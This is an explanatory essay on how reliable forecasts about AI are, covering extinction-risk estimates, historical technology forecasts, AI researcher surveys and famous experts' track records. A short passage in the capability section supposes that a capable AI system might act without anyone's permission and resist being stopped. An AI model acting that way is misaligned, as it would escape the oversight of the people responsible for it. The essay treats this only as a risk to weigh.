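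A forecaster could also derive the number from a theory. Sherlock Holmes put the chance of catching a suspect at two thirds because he had worked out that the man was searching a known set of plaster busts one by one. Asteroid researchers can also base their estimates on theory. AI forecasters have no such theory and must rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the low estimates from specialist forecasters.

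Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters can't explain a judgement, nobody could tell from their track record whether they systematically exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event. G does too, but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even for events with a one in a million chance. To be 95 per cent sure of F outscoring G, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

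That conclusion is too strong, because it relies on overall scores, which a few rare events hardly affect. A judge could look only at the events to which G gave 1 per cent. If the true chance of each was one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events would happen, whereas if 1 per cent was correct, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. An exaggeration to 10 per cent would be easier to detect, since 30 events in a row failing to happen would be about as strong evidence. The main problem is the lack of a reference class, because nobody has a list of such events that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for G's skill to carry over.

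Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest reasons why forecasters might give estimates that are too high. Some may have started forecasting because they already worried about extinction. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster unsure between several low numbers has an incentive to report a higher one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments need to justify restrictions on people's freedom, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is not enough. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates, and they prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the economy, because those forecasts can build up a track record.

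### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus when she answered Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. They also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, but do not say what range. Words like "negligible" hide such questions because people understand these words very differently.

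She gives an example of what numbers can add. One person puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. They agree that a cyberattack that used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day would worry them more. The first person had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, and would move to one in a thousand if it happened. The second had given it an 80 per cent chance, and would move only to 10.2 per cent. They therefore disagree about the next few years as well as about extinction, and what happens in those years can settle part of the argument.

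The example contains a mistake. Someone who gives the attack a 1 per cent chance, and extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance if the attack happens, already believes that the risk is at least one in 100,000, ten times the figure he started with. But the mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the example had used only the words "very unlikely" instead of numbers.

She also argues that forecasts can be useful for events without a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 per cent by 28 January and to 70 per cent on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Articles published during those weeks said that Russia would not invade, or probably would not.

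This is good evidence for forecasting wars, but not for forecasting extinction. States have invaded one another many times, reporters could see troops gathering, and the outcome was known within weeks. Hickman's better argument is that most of the value of forecasting lies in identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they also favour forecasts of nearer events. They disagree with her about whether the estimate for extinction itself adds anything that a government should use. A 10 per cent estimate probably doesn't if the forecaster can't say what it rests on. If the forecaster can break it into steps, readers can examine the steps even when they distrust the total.

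### Does unreliability favour either side?

Uncertainty about AI is not a reason to relax. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that because nobody can predict how AI will turn out, it will be fine. The same reasoning would imply that an unlabelled bottle of pills is safe to take. The opposite mistake is to say that because nobody can rule out extinction, we must act as though it were likely. That argument would apply equally to an alien invasion.

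An unreliable estimate, like an executive's self-serving warning, should leave a reader's own estimate about where it was before. If she raised hers to 10 per cent only because experts said so, she should bring it back down. If she reached 10 per cent by weighing the arguments herself, the experts' unreliability is a reason to doubt her own judgement too, but she can't infer from it whether her estimate is too high or too low.

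Someone who is unsure how large the risk is can still get a substantial figure by averaging over the possibilities. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 10 per cent, her average is 5 per cent, almost all of which comes from the higher figure. If she gives the higher figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the average falls to 0.1 per cent. Much of the argument about extinction is about how much weight to give the higher figure, and she has no reference class for that either.

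Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasters might overstate the risk but set aside why they might understate it. They acknowledge this and explain that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for governments, but a reader who only wants to know how large the risk is has to consider errors in both directions. The rule is open to question even for governments, because people who never agreed to a risk of death are also owed a justification by those who impose it.

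A reader who commented on their essay made the same point about policy. If governments can't tell from unreliable estimates whether the risk is negligible or high, they should ask how well each policy would work in both cases. A register of accidents might do far too little if the risk were high, and a ban on advanced AI would waste a great deal if it were negligible.

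## How well have experts forecast new technologies, including AI?

Experts have usually been better at predicting what people will invent than when. In AI, some of the field's founders expected human-level machines decades too soon, while most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated the pace of progress. AI researchers have no track record of forecasting extinction, so their record of forecasting technology has to be used instead.

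### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". By the usual account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", but by the end of 1942 Fermi was running the first one. By his own account in 1908, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

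The philosopher Toby Ord tells all three stories in *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we ought to be sceptical of it, but "not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky uses the same stories in an essay arguing that there may be no clear sign that human-level AI is close until somebody has built it. He reasons that if Fermi and Wright could misjudge their own inventions, AI researchers who feel that human-level AI is far away could be just as wrong.

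Michael Aird agrees with much of this, but argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that the stories are weaker evidence than they seem, drawing mostly on Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the timing was no coincidence, and Rutherford may even have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Fermi, when asked what he meant by "remote", said ten per cent. Events with that probability do sometimes happen, so his forecast may not have been a mistake. The only evidence for Wright's forecast is his own memory of a private remark, which he may have embellished over the years or made in a moment of frustration.

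Some of Aird's readers thought he had helped Ord's case, because if dismissing an invention can provoke somebody into inventing it, forecasting is even harder than Ord said. Anyone who heard Fermi say "remote possibility" and stopped worrying was also misled, even if the ten per cent he had in mind was a sensible estimate. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

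Aird's better objection is that Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell hand-picked the stories. They looked for examples of experts being wrong and found a few, mostly the same ones. They could have found a few whether experts' forecasts were right 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The stories show that a confident dismissal doesn't settle the matter, but not how often dismissals are wrong. I'd add that flight and nuclear energy would be on most lists of the century's hundred most important inventions. If even those two surprised the people closest to them, the chance of another such surprise isn't negligible.

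### What happens when somebody scores the whole list

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and counted it as accurate if the average grade was 2 or better. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent passed. The experts gave good grades to the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of the worst grades to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

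Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree that 90 to 95 per cent of these innovations were very likely. They described a second list, of "less likely" innovations, as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given everything on the first list a probability above 83 per cent. Fewer than half of those innovations happened. Kahn and Wiener did say that they weren't trying to predict the future, but it is hard to read "very likely" as anything other than a prediction.

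The US Defense Department paid for a much larger study. According to Carie Mullins's 2012 report, analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them for whether the event had happened and how close it was to the predicted date. An earlier round of the project had checked 310 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that forecasts from six of the eight methods were better than random guesses, and that those extending a numerical trend did best.

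Mullins and three co-authors also published a journal article on this work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Only two of the nine attributes they examined made a statistically significant difference: the method and how far ahead the forecast looked. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The study's scoring rule allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length in either direction, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out and still pass. About 38 per cent of forecasts of up to ten years passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The rule allowed a thirty-year forecast to be nine years out, so a stricter test doesn't explain the poor result for long forecasts.

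*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found far more accurate forecasts. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. The scores could range from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

Long-range forecasts were 14 per cent accurate in one study and 76 per cent in another, and much of the difference comes from how the studies scored them. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of drone by 2020, and they had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true, because they only asked whether a working system existed by 2020. The other study would count it as false, because its rule required the drone to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott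 and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge, and they turned "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available", a change that could have lowered the forecasters' score as easily as raised it.

The studies agree that information technology is easier to forecast than most other technologies. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy scores were 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) also found that forecasts about computing and communications were much more accurate than the rest, with about 80 per cent correct. He suggests this was because the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is a better reason to trust AI forecasts based on measured trends than to trust a researcher's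 intuition about when machines will match people.

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed these studies in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Few forecasters stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge, because being right half the time is excellent for forecasts made with 50 per cent confidence but dreadful for those made with 95 per cent. There is also usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with, and anyone can get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

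The studies all leave out inventions that nobody forecast, as Kott and Perconti admit about their own. For a reader worried about AI, this is the biggest gap, because a danger that everyone missed would not lower any of these scores.

### Human-level machines by 1978

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar prediction to 1994, give or take ten years.

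These were bad forecasts, but some of the most quoted ones are less clear cases. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources in a separate study of AI's history. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable (for example, it called Alan Turing "Ronald"). Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He added that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant a machine with human-level intelligence. I think Muehlhauser is being generous. Simon was explaining which jobs it would still make economic sense to give to people, and a machine could be capable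 of all of them and still be more useful elsewhere. His forecast had failed by 1980 on either reading.

Simon and Minsky weren't typical of their field either, though people remember Minsky's forecast better than the more cautious ones. In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Only 27 per cent said within 20 years, while 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said longer. Nearly three quarters were therefore right that it would take more than 20 years.

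Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasting gives less support than one might expect to the argument that we should discount AI researchers' predictions because they have always promised too much. He found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when leading researchers expected human-level machines soon. After those predictions failed, older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming, and few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring orders for computers. One clear case of the field's leaders being far too optimistic is weak evidence of a pattern. Muehlhauser also admits that he might have believed the early predictions at the time.

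In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and could not find a real difference between those made by experts and those made by everyone else. More than a third of the predictions, whatever decade they were made in, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. This weakens the case for deferring to experts on dates, because if their knowledge helped, their dates should differ from those of amateurs. But a collection of published predictions is a poor sample of expert opinion. In one such collection that Muehlhauser examined, about 70 per cent of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom a single blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012, so it probably contained few independent opinions.

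### AI researchers grade well, then badly

The AI Impacts surveys avoid that problem by asking a wide sample of researchers the same questions each time. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the results in mid-2023 and found the median forecasts astonishingly good. Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later or not yet. Only one result fell outside the range that the researchers were 90 per cent sure of. (They had been almost certain that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then.)

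In the summer of 2022, 740 researchers, most of them new to the survey, answered the same questions. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Respondents may have been confused by being asked when something would happen that already had. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

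The score of nine to nil looks worse than it is. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so by mid-2023 no forecast could yet have proved too early. The size of the errors is stronger evidence against the researchers. More of the dates have since passed, and the table gives both forecasts for some of the milestones. The outcomes come from Alexander, except the one for the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students.

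| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
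| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human scored 90. The result is self-reported and the exam was already public, but even if we wait for a stricter test, the forecast of 2051 was too late by decades. Forecasts for research mathematics have been no better. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. In 2023 it was 22 years away, or about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The estimate had moved eight years later while AI was improving faster than anyone in the survey had expected, and by 2026 AI systems were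 already contributing new proofs.

In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers also gave at least a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do each of two practical tasks without help by 2028: build a payment website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents were doing work of this kind by 2026. The forecasts allowed for an early arrival, so they don't count heavily against the researchers, but like the rest they suggest that AI progressed faster than researchers expected.

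Alexander doubts that the 2016 group was simply wiser, because its answers changed with the question. When asked for the year in which AI would have a 50 per cent chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, researchers said 2020, but they also said 50 per cent when asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026. He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and would choose much the same number whenever they were asked. The typical forecast date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half the six years that this habit alone would produce. The 2016 group may have looked prescient because progress over the next few years happened to match the number of years they chose. In 2022 researchers got the order wrong as well as the dates, with almost no correlation between the tasks they expected AI to master first and those it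 did master.

The researchers' dates for machines that outperform people at every task show the same slow adjustment. Portfolio reports a median of 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. If forecasters have made full use of the evidence, nobody should be able to guess which way they will move next. Given what happened with the milestones, three moves in a row towards an earlier date make it likely, though not certain, that the researchers were underreacting.

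### The panel's first results

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked for forecasts over much shorter periods. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members estimated how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

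A reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems. The model had solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three. Each extra problem adds almost 7 percentage points, so the jump was large partly because the test was small. Still, the forecasters knew what the test was, and their median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two problems.

In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone chosen for a record of accurate short-term forecasts) expected 3.5. The Forecasting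 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR added an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This was nearly all the increase that the two groups expected by the end of the year, which was more than seven months away.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. Todd says he also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.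 His article covers a short period of unusually fast progress, so it can't show who would forecast best in a slower one.

The verdict on a forecast can change within months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in early 2025, described AI surpassing people at a wide range of mental tasks by 2027. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors judged in February 2026 that progress had run at about two thirds of the pace they had expected, and moved the likely date to between 2029 and 2032. By November they had changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if these figures are right, AI was speeding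 up research about five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, automated researchers will probably outperform the best all-human team in 2027.

The February and November verdicts can both be right, because they used different measures and were made nine months apart. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3, the scenario would look much less accurate.

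### From too fast to too slow

Simon, Minsky and Good expected AI to advance faster than it did. In the Defense Department's project, which covered many technologies, events were as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. Errors in the 2016 survey of AI researchers were evenly balanced too. As late as July 2021, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress to be too fast, based on 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2022, forecasters clearly began to underestimate progress instead. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, and the panel's results suggest that the surprises continued into 2026.

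Two explanations fit this history. Researchers who had heard about the broken promises of the 1960s may have learned to be cautious and stayed that way once the technology started working. Or, if Alexander is right that forecasters tend to name a date a comfortable distance away, their habits never changed much. Good's guesses in 1959, 1962 and 1970, for example, were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. Someone who always says "about twenty years" will be too optimistic while progress is slow and too pessimistic when it speeds up.

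Correcting AI forecasts by a fixed amount is risky. Someone who had learned from the 1960s to add thirty years to every date would have been badly wrong about the 2020s. Subtracting ten years now, because recent forecasts underestimated progress, assumes that progress will keep exceeding expectations, which a shortage of computing power or money could prevent. Forecasts that looked further ahead were also less accurate, at least in the Defense Department's project. A researcher who was off by two years on a milestone in 2025 could easily be off by twenty on the arrival of superintelligence, in either direction.

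### Predicting a machine and predicting what it does to us

The forecasts in this record were mostly about what machines would be able to do, whereas a warning of extinction is about what would happen to people afterwards. Suppose two researchers correctly predicted in 2020 that AI would write most software at some companies by 2026, but one puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Their success shows that both understand the pace of AI, but it gives no reason to prefer either figure.

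George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. These are old predictions about inventions far less strange than AI, so I wouldn't rely on the exact result. But the study is evidence against the idea that the people who build a technology are especially good at foreseeing its consequences.

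An invention's effects depend on choices that its inventors don't control. Kahn and Wiener expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and both superpowers tried it, but the fallout made it unattractive. C. P. Snow correctly predicted in 1960 that China would soon have the bomb, but he wrongly predicted that one of the new bombs would go off within ten years. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists also looks mistaken. In 2025 AI companies launched the web-browsing agents that *AI 2027* had led people to expect, but Observer reports that the browsers struggled to find users and that a shopping service OpenAI tried with Walmart produced disappointing results.

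Experts' poor record of predicting when technologies will arrive doesn't refute their warnings. For years, scientists raised and lowered their estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but the danger was real throughout.

Forecasts of capability matter to the risk because AI would have to become powerful before it could cause a catastrophe. The expert panel's median estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow. A reader who accepts both figures, treats these as the only possibilities for simplicity, and gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance would put the overall risk at 4.4 per cent. If the surprises since 2022 persuaded her to double the chance of rapid progress to 60 per cent, her estimate would rise to 6.8 per cent. The whole increase would come from expecting powerful machines sooner, and she would still be relying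 on the panel's judgement of how dangerous they would be.

Unlike a bomb or a browser, which does nothing until a person decides to use it, a sufficiently capable AI system might act without anyone's permission. That would narrow the gap between what it can do and what it does, which makes forecasts of capability more relevant to AI than they were to nuclear mining. But the harm would still depend on what the system was trying to achieve and whether people could stop it, and a researcher can predict every benchmark score correctly without knowing either.

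## Are famous experts, or worried ones, more accurate than others?

Famous experts forecast only slightly better than their colleagues, if at all. A famous name therefore adds little weight to a warning of extinction or to LeCun's reassurance. Nobody has shown that people who worry about AI are generally better or worse forecasters than people who don't.

### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest test of professional commentators and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Between the 1980s and 2003 he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination,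 which is how much higher their probabilities were for things that happened than for things that didn't.

The average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave every outcome a probability of one third, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events that experts had called impossible or nearly impossible took place. Specialists did no better in their own subject than well-read experts from other fields. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than little-known ones.

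Tetlock explained this with Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea, forecast worse, especially when they looked far ahead in their own subject. They also make better television, and producers may prefer guests who sound sure, so fame itself need not harm anyone's judgement. In the debate about AI, Yudkowsky's near certainty of doom and LeCun's dismissal ("complete B.S.") are easier to quote than Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

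A Turing Award brings a different kind of fame, since a committee of computer scientists gives it for technical work. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested something closer to it. The team ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. The experts rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else in the room would do in a test. They then estimated five to ten quantities from their own field, such as unpublished experimental results. Burgman's team measured how far each person's best guesses were from the truth, on a scale that stopped any one wild answer from dominating.

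The experts largely agreed about who was best. Their ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even though some groups had only one-minute introductions to go by. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the experts discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that the highly regarded experts were closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

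Burgman and colleagues are right to conclude that status can't be used to pick out the accurate experts, but it may still be weakly related to accuracy. The workshops could easily have missed a moderate effect, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in the smallest group, of 13 people, or 0.4 in the largest, of 25, to count as significant. After discussion, higher status went with greater accuracy in five of the six correlations. Pooling all six gives a correlation of about 0.18, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If that correlation is real, status accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

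The group's average answer was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's, and often much more accurate. The comparison slightly favors the group, because the researchers used the group's answers from after the discussion and the individual's from before it, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

If the same holds in AI, a laureate's opinion deserves slightly more weight than an ordinary well-informed researcher's, and much less than the opinions of fifty researchers who reached their views independently. Even this assumes that the laureate's work has prepared him for the question. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that superior performance in one field transfers very little to others. Hinton won his prize for work on training neural networks, which gave him little practice in predicting how governments and companies would respond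 to a dangerous AI system.

### Weighting experts by their answers

Burgman's team recommends testing experts instead of trusting their reputations. The mathematician Roger Cooke published a way to do this in 1991. An analyst gives the experts a set of questions whose answers she knows and they don't. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values create four bands, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

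Suppose there are *N* questions. Write *p* for the share of answers that should fall in a band and *s* for the share that did. Cooke measures the mismatch as

2*N* × the sum over the four bands of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Here are the scores of three invented experts who each answer 20 questions.

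| Expert | True answers in each band | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

Expert B misses the truth four times instead of the expected two and loses some weight. Expert C is far too confident, because his ranges should contain the truth nine times in ten but do so only half the time. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold gets no weight, so Expert C would normally have no influence on the final estimate, however famous he was.

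Analysts have used the method to assess volcanoes and nuclear accidents, but researchers have argued about how much it helps. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested it on questions that the analysts hadn't used to set the weights, and found that it didn't reliably beat a plain average. Cooke and a colleague later ran larger tests of the same kind, and the method did better.

Questions that would test experts' judgment of extinction risk are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be scored within a year may have little to do with extinction, and clearly relevant ones may take decades to resolve. For example, an analyst could ask AI researchers to predict how much computing power next year's largest model will use, but accurate answers would show only that they understand the industry.

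Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a partial substitute for scoring forecasts against real outcomes, called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The forecasters find out within days how well they did, even if the event is 25 years away. In theory, careful forecasters who expect the other team to be careful too will do best by trying to forecast the event accurately. But if both teams share a mistake, the method rewards forecasters for predicting that mistake. Its inventors rank it below scoring against real outcomes, and say researchers should treat it warily until it has been shown to work on questions with known answers.

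### Five researchers' forecasts

The leading figures in the debate about AI have made some forecasts with dates. The ones below are specific enough to check, now or once their dates have passed.

| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2016 | Within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would do better than radiologists | True of some narrow tests by 2020, but not of the job |
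| LeCun | January 2022 | No AI trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
| Marcus | December 2022 | GPT-4 would still make up facts and reason unreliably | Right when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 |
| Yudkowsky | about 2001 | AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
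| Yudkowsky | late 2021 | At least a 16% chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It did so in July 2025 |
| Bengio | 2023 | Human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away | Open until the 2040s |

The most famous wrong forecast is Hinton's. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would soon do better. He was right about what deep learning could do with a scan, and in 2020 a team at Google reported an AI system that outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms in a test. But he didn't know the profession well. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and demand for them has grown. The Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken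 too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

LeCun made the opposite mistake. He said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn the fact about the table, because nobody bothers to write it down. He chose the example because he thought text alone couldn't supply the answer, so he was wrong even if chatbots can give the right answer without understanding tables. In March 2023 he also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the present type, which generate text one piece at a time, but that forecast can't be checked until 2028.

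Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has a better short-term record than either, partly because he makes safer predictions. He predicted that GPT-4 would make up facts, but all earlier models had done so, and anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have predicted the same. He has also made a riskier forecast, betting Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery.

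Yudkowsky's early forecast was badly wrong, though he made it in his early twenties and has since disowned what he wrote in those years. His forecast about the mathematics olympiad was better than most. Christiano, who was arguing with him about how suddenly AI would improve, put the chance of a gold medal at about 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's estimate was twice that. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, though the challenge they discussed was slightly different from the one that AI companies met. In 2017 he also bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 2030. Caplan paid his stake in advance because he couldn't pay it if he lost. Yudkowsky joked that he was hoping to profit from Caplan's habit of winning his bets, so the wager isn't a reliable guide to what he believes.

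Bengio has made fewer forecasts that can be checked. He and Hinton both predicted human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, in the spring or summer of the same year, though Hinton had little confidence in that range. Both had previously expected it to take much longer. The two laureates changed their minds at about the same time, after seeing the same systems, so their forecasts should not be counted as independent.

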